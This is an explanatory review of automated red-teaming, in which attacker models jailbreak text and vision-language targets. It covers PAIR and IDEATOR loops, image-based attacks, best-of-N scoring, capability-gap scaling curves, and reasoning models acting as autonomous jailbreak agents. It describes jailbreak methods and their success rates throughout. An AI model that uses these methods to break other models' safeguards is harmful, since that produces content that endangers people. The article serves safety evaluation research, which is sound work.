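# Using stronger AI models to generate adversarial attacks against weaker multimodal models

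## How one model is used to attack another

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else exploits them. AI developers use it to look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that bypass a model's safety training and get it to produce content it should refuse. People first did this by hand, and many still do. Manual testing is slow, and Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) argued in *HarmBench* that human testers cannot cover the full range of odd situations a model might encounter.

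In automated red-teaming, an attacker model writes the attack, a target model answers it, and a judge decides whether the answer is harmful. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 129 papers, treats this as a search problem. Some of the enormous number of possible inputs may make the target answer harmfully, and the attacker has to find them. If it finds none, an evaluator can't tell from that result alone whether the target is safe or the attacker searched badly.

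### What images add

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images as well as text and answers in text. Many VLMs have three parts: an image encoder, which turns a picture into numbers; a language model already trained on text; and a connecting module, which converts the encoder's output into the form the language model uses for words. In MiniGPT-4, an open VLM, the connecting module is a single layer, and its builders did not change the encoder or the language model. The language model keeps its safety training, but that training was done in text.

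Harmful content can now reach a model in more ways. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) lists the content of the picture, any words embedded in it, its spatial layout, and the context that image and text create together. The last is difficult for filters, because a filter that checks the image and text separately passes both if each is harmless alone. In *MME-Safety*, Shi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built test cases in which a neutral image and a harmless sentence become a harmful request only in combination. One example sets up a fraud by pairing a picture of elderly people with a text about building trust.

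In an early study, *MM-SafetyBench*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) moved the dangerous key phrase of a question from the text into an image, then tried the result on LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM. For questions about illegal activity, the smaller version of the model gave harmful answers 5% of the time with text alone, 23% when the image was a generated picture of the key phrase, and 79% when the image showed the phrase in black letters on white. They hypothesized that a relevant image activates the connecting module, and that developers typically train this module on data without safety examples.

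In newer models, the gap between text and image safety has changed but not closed. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten VLMs, pairing every harmful image with the same neutral question. Refusal rates ranged from 10% to 93% across models for harmful scenes, and from 62% to 100% for harmful text rendered as an image. Models now refuse written-out phrases, like the one that jailbroke LLaVA-1.5, more readily than harmful scenes, presumably because a model that reads the words can apply its text training to them. Li and colleagues also traced text refusal to about 88 neurons on average, under 0.01% of the total, but found no comparably small group for harmful pictures. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) reached a compatible conclusion without examining the models' internals, finding that safety training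 in text does not automatically carry over to the same intent in visual form.

Adding an image to an attack may make it less likely to succeed on some models and more likely on others. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a blank white canvas to requests and changed nothing else. Three of four commercial models then refused harmless but sensitive-sounding questions more often, with Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate rising from 12% to 63%. The canvas also lowered attack success on truly harmful requests by 5 to 18 percentage points, but the effect was reversed on two open-weight models.

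### The loop and its parts

Most model-written attacks follow a loop that Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, set out for text-only models under the name PAIR. *IDEATOR* (2024) added pictures to it. With the image steps included, it goes like this:

1. The evaluator picks a harmful request from a benchmark. This fixes the goal, so that the attacker can't claim success for getting the target to say something else that is mildly bad.
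2. The attacker writes the text for the target and a description of an image to go with it.
3. An image generator draws the picture. The attacker needs this helper because a VLM can read images but, as a rule, outputs only text.
4. The target receives picture and text together and answers. In PAIR and IDEATOR it sees only the current attempt, with no memory of earlier ones, and so has no chance to notice that someone keeps trying.
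5. A judge reads the answer and scores it.
6. If the attack failed, the attacker looks at what it sent and what came back, and revises. In IDEATOR it writes a short analysis of the failure before it drafts the next text and image description.

The loop stops when the judge reports a success or the attempts run out.

Four benchmarks supply many of the requests:

- HarmBench, from Mazeika and colleagues, holds 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 that combine a request with an image, and comes with a classifier that can serve as judge.
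- StrongREJECT pairs 313 forbidden requests with a grader of how useful an answer would be to someone with bad intentions; Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built both.
- AdvBench is a list of 520 harmful requests that a language model wrote. It repeats itself a good deal (Souly and colleagues counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions), and researchers often use a subset of 50 or 100.
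- MM-SafetyBench, from Liu and colleagues, contains 5,040 text-image pairs across 13 scenarios.

One model can fill several roles. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), DeepMind's Gopher was both attacker and target, and a much smaller Gopher was the judge. In one attack from *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), the target rewrote the requests used to attack it and checked its own answers for refusals.

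Using the same judge to guide an attack and to measure its final success is risky, because the attacker may only learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Mazeika and colleagues found several earlier papers that evaluated attacks with the same metric the attacks had optimised. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) used separate judges. The attacker model also scored answers during the attack, and the HarmBench classifier, which played no part in that loop, rescored every answer afterwards. For IDEATOR's main results, people assessed the answers.

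Judges also make different kinds of mistakes. Chao and colleagues compared the verdicts of six judges with the majority vote of three human experts on 100 prompts and answers. GPT-4 agreed with the humans 88% of the time but flagged 16% of the harmless cases as jailbreaks. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, agreed only 76% of the time and missed 47% of the real jailbreaks, but it wrongly flagged only 7% of the harmless cases. They chose Llama Guard because they thought an evaluation should avoid calling harmless behaviour a jailbreak, so their reported success rates are probably too low.

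Some judges give a score instead of a yes or no. The StrongREJECT grader gives a refusal zero. It rates any other answer on how specific and convincing it is, then averages the two ratings after rescaling them to run from 0 to 1. A fluent but useless answer therefore scores close to zero, whereas a judge that only checks for refusal phrases would count it as a successful attack.

### Counting successes

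Papers usually report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which the attack worked. A few papers instead use the name for an average harmfulness grade. The query budget is the number of attempts the attack may make on one request. Under best-of-N scoring, the attack counts as successful on a request if any of its N attempts worked.

Suppose an evaluator runs ten requests with three attempts each, and the judge returns these labels:

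| Request | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | harmful | harmful | harmful |
| 2 | safe | harmful | safe |
| 3 | safe | safe | harmful |
| 4 | safe | harmful | safe |
| 5 to 10 | safe | safe | safe |

The attack success rate (ASR) depends on how the same 30 answers from the same target are scored. On first attempts alone, the attack succeeded on one of the ten requests, an ASR of 10%. Across all attempts, six of the 30 answers were harmful, which gives 20%. Best-of-3 scoring gives 40%, because four of the ten requests produced a harmful answer at least once in three attempts.

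Allowing more attempts can greatly raise the chance that an attack succeeds. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a 1% chance per attempt, which grows to about 60% over 90 attempts. The formula is only a guide because real requests differ in difficulty. With p at 20%, it predicts 49% for the table above, but the true figure is lower because half the harmful answers were responses to one request.

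They also tried repetition without an attacker model, sending 50 AdvBench requests in their original wording to Llama 2, a text-only model. A judge following the StrongREJECT criteria found no successes with one answer per request, but counted half the requests as broken with 100 answers per request. Some of the collected answers were incoherent or off topic, so the 50% figure calls for some caution, but a single refusal is still weak evidence that the model will keep refusing the same request.

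PAIR used up to 90 queries, split into 30 parallel conversations of at most three attempts each. Chao and colleagues preferred many short conversations because most jailbreaks appeared on the first or second attempt, with diminishing returns after that. The method's success therefore seems to depend as much on starting over many times as on revising prompts. A query budget counts only messages to the target, not the computation used by the attacker, the judge, and the image generator.

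PAIR and IDEATOR are black-box attacks, in which the attacker sees only the target's answers. A white-box attacker also has the target's weights and can calculate gradients, which show how a small change to the input would shift the output. Outsiders who test a commercial model through its public interface have only black-box access.

### From hand-written prompts to multimodal attackers

People wrote the early jailbreaks and traded role-play scripts and other templates online. Perez and colleagues showed in 2022 that a language model could write some of the attacks instead. Gopher generated half a million questions for a chatbot version of itself, and 3.7% of them drew offensive replies. Training the attacker further with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for eliciting offensive replies, raised the rate above 40%. The attacker also came to rely on one trick, so 78% of its questions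 contained the word "invisible".

Other researchers used gradients to create attacks. GCG, a 2023 method, adjusts a string of characters until the target complies, and the string usually looks like gibberish. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (2023) applied the same approach to images, changing pixels until the target gave harmful answers. These attacks need white-box access and often work less well on models other than the one they were tuned on.

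PAIR appeared in October 2023 and needed neither human writers nor gradients. Against Vicuna, an open text model, it succeeded on 88% of requests, with an average of ten queries per success. GCG succeeded on 56%, with about 256,000 queries per request.

Researchers took longer to use attacker models for image attacks. MM-SafetyBench used a language model to write the questions and extract key phrases, but the attack itself followed a fixed, human-designed procedure. *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow* (2024) reported that visual instruction tuning, which trains a language model to follow instructions about pictures, leaves it more prone to jailbreaks. *IDEATOR*, from the same year, used a VLM as the attacker and describes it as the first red-team VLM aimed at other VLMs.

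### Stronger, equal and weaker attackers

The capability gap is the attacker's score on a general benchmark minus the target's. Red-teaming is strong-to-weak when the gap is positive and weak-to-strong when it is negative, as when someone tests a new frontier model with an older open one. The two models can also be equal, as when Gopher attacked Gopher or, in IDEATOR's main experiment, MiniGPT-4 attacked MiniGPT-4. Panfilov and colleagues found that the success of text-only attacks drops sharply once the target is more capable than the attacker.

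Evaluators have reason to use a strong attacker, because a weak one can make an unsafe model look safe. A confirmed jailbreak proves that the target has a weakness, but a failed attack proves only that this attacker didn't find one within its budget. Setting aside the judge's errors, ASR is therefore a lower bound on the target's vulnerability. Chao and colleagues ran PAIR on Vicuna three times with the same budget, changing only the attacker. The attack succeeded on 88% of requests with Mixtral, an open model, as the attacker, 78% with Vicuna itself, and 69% with GPT-3.5.

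Chao and colleagues were somewhat surprised that GPT-3.5 came last, since by their count it was the largest of the three models. They suggested that its safety training, which the other two lacked, got in the way of writing attacks, and that open models were easier to keep to the required output format. They didn't test either explanation.

A well-trained model treats a request to write a jailbreak as a harmful request. According to Panfilov and colleagues, safety-aligned models typically refuse to take part in red-teaming, which is why earlier studies kept to attackers with little safety training, such as Vicuna and Mixtral. Similarly, IDEATOR's main attacker was the Vicuna version of MiniGPT-4 because Vicuna is more permissive than Llama models, which often resist.

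An attacker model may fail because it is bad at attacking or because it refused to attack, and a plain success rate doesn't separate the two, so attackers are hard to compare. Panfilov and colleagues avoided this problem by training 22 open-weight models not to refuse before using them as attackers. They used closed models, including OpenAI's o3, the most capable model in the study, only as targets.

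## The study that measured the capability gap, in text

Chao and colleagues compared three attackers on a single target. Panfilov and colleagues compared 22 attackers on up to 29 targets, in more than 600 pairs, to find out how an attack's success depends on the capability gap between the two models. They tested only text, so the results may not carry over to multimodal attacks.

### Attackers, targets and attack methods

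The attackers came from five families of open-weight models (Llama 2, Llama 3, Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen2.5) and had between half a billion and 72 billion parameters. Panfilov and colleagues altered them so that they would not refuse to write attacks. The targets were the unaltered versions of the same models, along with closed models such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3.

The researchers compared all of these models using MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers 14 subject areas, including mathematics, law and psychology. A model's score is the share of questions it answers correctly, and guessing earns about 0.11. The weakest attacker scored 0.15 and the strongest, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 0.62. The alteration changed each attacker's score by at most four points, but it lowered some scores on a separate instruction-following test by as much as 18 points. Those attackers may have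 succeeded less often as a result, because an attack prompt in the wrong format counted as a failed attempt.

The study used four attack methods:

- PAIR ran as five parallel conversations of five attempts each.
- TAP also revises its prompts, but it keeps the two most promising ones from each round and writes several new versions of both.
- Crescendo holds one continuous conversation with the target, which starts harmlessly and moves towards the harmful request by small steps.
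- PAP rewrites the request with a different persuasion strategy each time and makes no use of earlier failures.

Each method had 24 or 25 attempts at each of the first 50 requests in HarmBench, and the HarmBench classifier scored the answers on a best-of-N basis. When several methods were run on the same pair of models, Panfilov and colleagues kept the highest success rate. A figure of 80% for a pair therefore means that the best method, with up to 25 attempts per request, succeeded on 40 of the 50 requests. This counting is generous, but it suits their interest in the worst case, since one strong attacker is enough to break into a system.

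### From the gap to a predicted success rate

Section by section of the exam, a gain of ten points does not always mean the same thing. Moving from 0.20 to 0.30 takes a weak model to a slightly less weak one, while moving from 0.89 to 0.99 removes nearly all of the remaining errors. Panfilov and colleagues therefore converted the scores with the logit function, which stretches the scale near 0 and 1:

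logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

On this scale the step from 0.20 to 0.30 is worth about 0.5, and the step from 0.89 to 0.99 about 2.5.

The researchers also tried three other definitions of the capability gap. The logarithm of the ratio between the two scores fitted the data marginally better than the logit gap, and the plain difference fitted a little worse. They kept the logit gap because they expect it to work better once models score near the top of the exam, where they had little data.

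For each target, they then fitted a straight line that relates the gap to ASR, after converting ASR with the same function:

logit(ASR) = k × gap + b

The line becomes an S-shaped curve when converted back into percentages. ASR is close to zero for attackers much less capable than the target, rises steeply in the middle and flattens out near 100%. The median line across targets has k = 1.73 and b = −0.79.

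An attacker that scores 0.62 and a target that scores 0.40 have logits of 0.49 and −0.41, a gap of about 0.90. Multiplying the gap by 1.73 and subtracting 0.79 gives 0.76, and 1 / (1 + e^−0.76) is about 68%. The same line predicts 31% for two models with equal scores, and 9% if the 0.40 model attacks the 0.62 model.

These percentages assume that b is the intercept, as the paper's appendix defines it. But the appendix also lists fitted lines for individual targets, and these don't agree with an intercept of −0.79. Panfilov and colleagues excluded four early Llama models from the median. Of the other 23 targets, only one has an intercept that low, and the median intercept for the 23 is about 1.2.

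A likely explanation is that −0.79 is the midpoint of the curve, the gap at which an attack succeeds half the time. The line would then be 1.73 × (gap + 0.79), which has an intercept of 1.37, close to the listed values. The predictions change a great deal:

| Attacker's score | Target's score | Gap | ASR if −0.79 is the intercept | ASR if −0.79 is the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 68% | 95% |
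| equal | equal | 0 | 31% | 80% |
| 0.40 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 9% | 45% |

The midpoint version also fits better with the paper's conclusion that an attacker at least as capable as its target is highly effective. An evaluator who wants to predict a success rate from the curve should rerun the fit with the study's published code before relying on either column.

Both versions have the same slope, so in each, every additional unit of gap in the attacker's favor multiplies the odds of success by about 5.6. Against the target that scores 0.40, replacing an attacker of equal strength with one that scores 0.62 multiplies the odds by about 4.7.

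### How well the curve fits

An attacker's average success rate across all targets rose almost linearly with its exam score. The rank correlation between the two was above 0.84, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the attackers in the same order.

Stronger models were also harder to attack. The highest ASR any attacker achieved fell slowly as the target's score approached 0.62, the best attacker's score, then quickly once the target scored higher than that.

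No ASR exceeded 0.2 when the gap was below −3.5, which is roughly the gap between an attacker that scores 0.15 and a target that scores 0.85. An attacker like that barely beats guessing on the exam, so its failure is weak evidence about attackers that are only moderately weaker than their targets.

For most of the models, the gap explains much of the variation in ASR, but not all of it. R², the share of the variation that a fitted line explains, averages about 0.6 across targets. It is 0.82 for Qwen2.5-32B but only 0.29 for o3 and 0.31 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The predicted ASR also varies widely between targets when the attacker and target have the same score. Excluding the four early Llama models, the listed fits range from 18% for Llama-3.2-1B to 95% for Qwen2.5-32B. How vulnerable a particular target is therefore seems at least as useful to know as the gap.

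Panfilov and colleagues also checked whether a curve fitted to one group of models could predict the results for another. The Qwen2.5 curve did best, and its predictions were close to the results for closed reasoning models that weren't used to fit it. Those reasoning models were all stronger than every attacker in the study.

Two of the researchers' choices may have made the curve look steeper than it is, or the strongest targets look safer than they are. They added the plain harmful request, with no attacker involved, as an extra data point and gave it the capability score that guessing would earn. That request got only one attempt, while the real attackers got up to 25, which pulls down the low end of the curve. Because of the cost, they also didn't run Crescendo or PAP on the closed models. Those two methods tended to do better on robust targets, although TAP and PAIR did better overall.

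The pattern also held for a different set of requests. Panfilov and colleagues repeated the PAIR attacks on 50 requests from ClearHarm, a collection of unambiguously harmful queries about catastrophic risks. Every attacker did better than on HarmBench, which may be surprising given the subject matter, but success again rose with exam score. The correlation was 0.62, compared with 0.67 on HarmBench for the same pairs of models. Both are well below the 0.84 for the best result from several attack methods, so the relationship looks looser when only one method is used.

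### Attack skill and the judge

Average attack success correlated more strongly with attackers' exam scores in social-science subjects, such as psychology, than with their scores in science and engineering. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that attackers may draw on psychological insight and persuasion, much as human con artists do. They conclude that developers should test how persuasive and manipulative their models are, as well as how much hazardous technical knowledge they have.

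This is a correlation between exam scores and attack success, and the researchers caution that it doesn't establish a cause. Stronger models do better in nearly every subject, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one ability, and answering multiple-choice questions about psychology is quite different from persuading someone. To show that persuasion is the cause, someone would have to change a model's persuasive ability while keeping its other abilities the same.

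Earlier attack methods often used an expensive model such as GPT-4 to judge answers during the attack, on the assumption that better feedback produces better attacks. Panfilov and colleagues tested this by running PAIR with two fixed attackers, Vicuna-7B and Llama-3-8B, and varying only the strength of the judge.

More capable judges agreed more closely with the HarmBench classifier. When the judge chose one of the 25 prompts, the success rate rose with the judge's capability, because a better judge picked a better prompt. But when the researchers counted a request as broken if any of the 25 attempts worked, the success rate was almost the same for every judge, so better judges had not helped the attacker write better prompts.

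It therefore makes sense for an evaluator who can check every answer afterwards to use a cheap judge during the attack and a reliable one at the end. The result fits the diminishing returns from revision that Chao and colleagues saw in PAIR. It may not apply to methods that make more use of the judge's feedback, or to an attacker who gets only a few tries.

### Targets that resist much stronger attackers

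Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B, Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-8B are exceptions to the general pattern, because they resisted far more capable attackers despite their low exam scores. Llama-2-7B, for example, scores about 0.21. Against it, the strongest attacker should succeed more than 90% of the time according to the median line, whether −0.79 is the intercept or the midpoint. The line fitted to Llama-2-7B's own results predicts about 12%, though it fits the data poorly.

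Panfilov and colleagues think Meta's training explains why these models differ. The Llama 2 models are known for refusing even some harmless questions, and Llama-3-8B appears to have had adversarial training, which exposes a model to attacks so that it learns to resist them. Later Llama models returned to the general pattern. The researchers excluded the four exceptions from the median line, which is reasonable for describing typical models. But the exceptions matter to someone testing a particular model, because that model might also be an exception.

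They also show why a strong attacker can't guarantee a high success rate. MMLU-Pro measures knowledge and reasoning, not how much effort a developer put into safety training, so it can only be a rough proxy for a target's defences. Panfilov and colleagues accept this and suggest that the amount of computation spent on safety training might be a better measure, but developers rarely publish it. They still consider MMLU-Pro scores useful because the scores predict results reasonably well for most of the models in the study, including closed ones.

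The attacker's exam score has a similar weakness. Someone could train a fairly weak model to write jailbreaks, and its attacks might then succeed far more often than those of other models with the same score. Panfilov and colleagues reply that existing attackers of this kind often work poorly on targets newer than the ones they were trained against. That was a fair description of the work available to them, but it gives no reason to expect the same problem with later training methods.

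### The forecast for human red-teamers

If success depends on the gap, any attacker whose ability stays the same will do worse as targets improve. Panfilov and colleagues applied this to people by treating a human red-teamer as an attacker with an MMLU-Pro score of 0.898 and using the median line to predict results against future models. The predicted success rate falls steadily, and they warn that manual red-teaming will become much less effective once models surpass human-level capability.

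How fast the human's success rate falls depends on whether b, −0.79, is the intercept or the midpoint, which is unresolved. Against a target that scores 0.95, the formula gives the human an 11% success rate if b is the intercept and 51% if it is the midpoint. Against a target that scores 0.99, the rates are about 1% and 6%. The logit scale makes the predictions sensitive to very small differences near the top score. Raising the target's score from 0.95 to 0.99 more than triples the gap, so a few badly worded exam questions could noticeably change the predictions.

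The forecast also rests on assumptions that the study couldn't test. No human attackers took part. The best attacker scored 0.62, so the score of 0.898 lies well outside the range of attackers used to fit the line. An overall exam score may be a poor measure of a person's skill at this work. If attack skill depends on social understanding, as the subject scores weakly suggest, a good human red-teamer could be much better at attacking models than their knowledge of chemistry or engineering would indicate.

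People also learn in ways that the tested methods don't. A red-teamer can reuse a trick that worked on one harmful request, whereas these attacks started afresh each time. Panfilov and colleagues recognise this, and their comparison of methods shows that it could matter. Better methods shifted the curve to the left, meaning that an attacker could succeed against a target further ahead of it. A new technique could therefore keep human testers useful for longer. But success rates would fall sooner if stronger safety training made future models as resistant as the early Llama models.

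The general argument seems sound because models are getting better at this and people are not improving much. But the forecast assumes that people will keep using today's methods against models with today's typical level of safety training, so it is better evidence that developers should prepare automated alternatives than for any particular success rate.

### How a weaker attacker fails

The capability curve shows that weaker attackers succeed less often, but not what goes wrong. A small experiment in *Strategize Globally, Adapt Locally* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) partly explains this. It uses GALA, an attack agent that converses with a text-only target. GALA adds tactics that work to a library, and after a failed attack it looks for wording that may have triggered a refusal and changes it on the next try. It also tracks how close the conversation is to the goal.

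GALA had up to five turns per conversation and a second conversation if it classified the first as a failure. The requests came from JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful behaviours, and GPT-4 judged the results. With Qwen2.5-72B as the attacker model, GALA succeeded on 87% of requests against Llama-3.1-8B. Chen and colleagues then replaced Qwen2.5-72B with GPT-3.5-Turbo, which they describe as weaker at reasoning, and GALA's success rate fell to 51%. The success rate of GOAT, an earlier agent that chooses from a fixed set of strategies, fell from 80% to 34% after the same change.

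The researchers saw two main problems in the conversations of the weaker attacker, GPT-3.5-Turbo. First, it tended to underestimate its progress, and it sometimes recorded a partly cooperative answer as a refusal, particularly when the text was long or complicated. Second, even when it had chosen a suitable tactic, its prompts were often so direct and detailed that the harmful purpose was easy to recognise.

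Misjudging progress can hurt GALA even though Panfilov and colleagues found that a better judge doesn't help the attacker, because GALA and PAIR use judgments differently. PAIR's 25 attempts included five fresh starts, and it needed only one success. GALA has at most two conversations, and its judgment of each answer determines what it does next. A wrong judgment can misdirect the rest of the conversation or end the attack before it has worked.

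The scaffold, meaning everything around the attacker model, also made some difference. GALA was 7 percentage points ahead of GOAT with the stronger attacker and 17 ahead with the weaker one, so its planning and learning seem to have made up for part of the attacker's weakness. But switching off GALA's learning while keeping Qwen2.5-72B lowered success by only 7 points, to 80%, whereas replacing Qwen2.5-72B with GPT-3.5-Turbo lowered it by 36.

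Some of that loss may have come from GPT-3.5-Turbo's safety training rather than its lower ability. Chen and colleagues had deliberately chosen less safety-trained models as attackers for their main tests. GPT-3.5 had also come last in Chao and colleagues' comparison, perhaps for the same reason. Unlike Panfilov and colleagues, Chen and colleagues did not alter their attackers, so their 36-point drop does not separate the effect of ability from that of safety training. It also comes from a single pair of attackers and one target.

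### Reasoning models as attackers

All the attackers in the capability-gap study were ordinary chat models. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, could be better at planning a conversation that jailbreaks the target. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, tested four of them as attackers: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. They used the models as released, without modifying them to prevent refusals.

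Each attacker received a harmful goal and instructions that included persuasion strategies. It then held a ten-turn conversation with each of nine targets, starting with a simple greeting. Unlike in PAIR, the target could see the whole conversation, so the attacker could build trust and escalate gradually. The researchers generated the 70 goals with Grok 3 and checked them by hand. Three judge models rated each of the targets' 25,200 answers for harmfulness from 0 to 5, where 5 meant detailed instructions that a layperson could follow.

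The headline success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 goals received the maximum harm score at least once, from any combination of attacker and target. It is not the share of individual attacks that worked. With four attackers, nine targets and ten turns, each goal had 360 chances, so this is a form of best-of-N scoring in which N covers different models as well as repeated attempts.

Success rates for individual attackers still combine results from all nine targets, but they are more informative. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, the preprint of the same study, gave the confidence intervals:

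| Attacker | Goals with a maximum harm score from any target | 95% confidence interval | Average harm score per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 81–95% | 1.85 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87% | 77–93% | 2.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | 60–81% | 1.70 |
| Qwen3 235B | 13% | 7–23% | 0.55 |

DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 Mini are too close to rank by the share of goals they reached. Grok 3 Mini has the higher average score largely because it kept asking for more detail and practical applications after a success. Gemini 2.5 Flash often thanked the target and stopped. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes withdrew on ethical grounds after it recognised that the jailbreak had worked, or began to summarise the target's answers.

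Qwen3 235B failed for more basic reasons. Against its instructions, it often told the target what questions it planned to ask or explained its strategy, and the target could then refuse. At other times it confused the two roles and tried to prevent a jailbreak. These failures have more to do with staying in role and keeping a plan hidden than with general knowledge, so a higher exam score might not have prevented them.

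To test whether reasoning explained the successes, Hagendorff and colleagues gave the same instructions to DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model with fairly weak safety training. On a random subset of the goals, only four of 900 answers received the maximum score, and the average was 0.89. They concluded that advanced reasoning is essential for a high success rate.

DeepSeek-V3, the one non-reasoning attacker, did much worse than three of the reasoning models, but its average was higher than that of a fourth, Qwen3 235B. Results from one such attacker on a subset of goals can't show what non-reasoning models can do in general. Chen and colleagues achieved high success rates with Qwen2.5-72B, also a non-reasoning model, although they used a more elaborate scaffold, a different judge and different targets.

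The attackers' instructions also mattered. Hagendorff and colleagues describe their setup as extremely simple, which it is compared with GALA, but the attacks did not seem to work when the attackers received only a brief order to jailbreak the target. In the main experiment, the instructions had suggested most of the persuasion strategies that the attackers used. The attackers could carry out a plan over a long conversation, but they showed little sign of inventing new tactics.

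Targets differed even more than attackers did. Across all four attackers, Claude 4 Sonnet gave an answer with the maximum harm score on only 2 of the 70 goals, or about 3%. The share was 33% for Llama 3.1 70B, 34% for o4-mini, 61% for GPT-4o, 71% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 90% for DeepSeek-V3. As with the early Llama models, capability alone doesn't explain why Llama 3.1 70B, one of the older targets, resisted better than several newer ones.

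Asking the harmful questions directly would have misrepresented these differences. In a control experiment without an attacker, all nine targets had low harm scores, and Claude 4 Sonnet's average was the third highest, even though it was the most resistant target under attack.

Hagendorff and colleagues did not measure the capability gap, so their results can't be placed on Panfilov and colleagues' curve. They tested one simple defence, a fixed reminder attached to every incoming message that told the target to refuse if the conversation had moved towards harm. When DeepSeek-R1 attacked on ten of the goals with the reminder in place, five of 900 answers reached the maximum score. The average of the highest scores fell from 4.0 to 2.6 with the same attacker and targets. They did not determine how many harmless requests the reminder would cause a model to refuse.

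## IDEATOR: from an equal attacker to a stronger one

The attackers that Panfilov, Chen, Hagendorff and their colleagues tested could send only text. *IDEATOR*, which a team from Fudan University, Huawei and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory presented at the computer-vision conference ICCV in 2025, lets the attacker send images too. In the main experiment, an open model from 2023 attacked a copy of itself. The team later built a benchmark and used Google's far more capable Gemini models to write its harder half. That half got more harmful answers, but the team changed so much besides the attacker that we can't tell from the results how much the attacker's strength mattered.

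### How the attack runs

IDEATOR adds pictures to PAIR's loop of attack and revision. Its image generator is a diffusion model, which makes a picture by gradually removing noise until the result fits a description. In the main experiment this was Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. The exchange looks like this:

attacker(goal) → text 1, image description 1

target(image 1, text 1) → answer 1

attacker(image 1, answer 1) → analysis 2, text 2, image description 2

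The first reply has no analysis because it has no answer to analyse yet. From the second attempt on, the attacker receives the generated picture along with the answer, so it can check whether the picture matches the attacker's description. A text-only model could write image descriptions but couldn't make that check.

The attacker gets no score from a judge, so it has to work out from the target's answer how close the attack came to succeeding. GPT-3.5-Turbo often got this kind of judgment wrong in Chen and colleagues' experiment. IDEATOR uses no special training for the attacker role, only a prompt with instructions and a few examples that specify the task and output format.

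The search has two settings, breadth and depth. Breadth is the number of separate streams, each of which starts afresh from the goal. Depth is the number of attempts within a stream, where each attempt revises the one before. IDEATOR used a breadth of seven and a depth of three, or 21 attempts per goal. The published algorithm runs all 21 attempts even if an early one works, and returns every text-image pair, which is convenient for building a benchmark.

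### MiniGPT-4 against itself

In the test between equals, the attacker and the target were both the Vicuna-13B version of MiniGPT-4. The researchers drew 100 goals at random from AdvBench and counted an attack as successful only if the answer was relevant and gave harmful content that someone could act on. *IDEATOR* reports an attack success rate of 94%, with an average of 5.34 queries. Without an attack, the target answered 35% of the goals harmfully.

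The plain requests seem to have had one attempt each, however, while the attacker had 21. An early version of the paper includes a breakdown by search size, which makes a fairer comparison possible:

| Depth (attempts per stream) | 1 stream | 3 streams | 5 streams | 7 streams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 64% | 78% | 85% |
| 2 | 55% | 76% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 68% | 80% | 90% | 94% |

With a single attempt, the attacker succeeded on 45% of the goals, only ten points more than the plain request. On 100 goals, a difference of that size could be due to chance. Letting the same attacker try more often added another 49 points. Chao and colleagues' three attackers were 19 points apart when they all had the same budget. The settings differ too much to compare the two figures closely, but if a study changes the attacker and the search size together, readers could easily mistake one effect for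 the other. For the same reason, readers comparing later systems with IDEATOR need to know how many attempts IDEATOR was allowed.

The breakdown also allows a rough comparison between revising an attack and starting again. Three attempts in one stream succeeded on 68% of the goals, and three fresh starts on 64%. Seven fresh starts reached 85%, while nine attempts in three streams reached 80%. These differences are small for 100 goals and give no strong reason to prefer revision, which fits what Chao and colleagues saw with PAIR.

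The researchers describe 5.34 as the average number of queries needed for a successful attack, which is hard to reconcile with the breakdown. If all the figures come from one run, and IDEATOR finishes one stream before starting the next, the 94 successes would average at most 4.74 queries, even with every success coming as late as the breakdown allows. Running the streams side by side would lower that average. Including the six failures, at 21 queries each, puts the average between 4.4 and 5.7, so the published figure probably includes them.

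### How much the comparison with other attacks shows

On the same 100 goals, the researchers also ran four white-box attacks and the fixed procedure from MM-SafetyBench. The best white-box attack, UMK, matched IDEATOR at 94%. UMK is an earlier method from some of the same researchers, and it optimises an image and a piece of text together. The other three white-box attacks reached between 50% and 85%, and MM-SafetyBench reached 66%.

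UMK and IDEATOR both reach 94%, but in different ways. UMK needs the target's weights and a set of training goals, but it then reuses one optimised attack for every new goal. IDEATOR needs neither, but it generates up to 21 new attacks for each goal. The comparison therefore supports the claim that a black-box attacker can match a white-box one, but it doesn't show that the two need similar effort.

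MM-SafetyBench is also a black-box method, but it follows a fixed recipe that people designed in advance, so it presumably had one attempt per goal. If so, its 66% was well ahead of the 45% that IDEATOR, which had a 2023 model write its own attacks, reached with one attempt. IDEATOR needed about three attempts to catch up.

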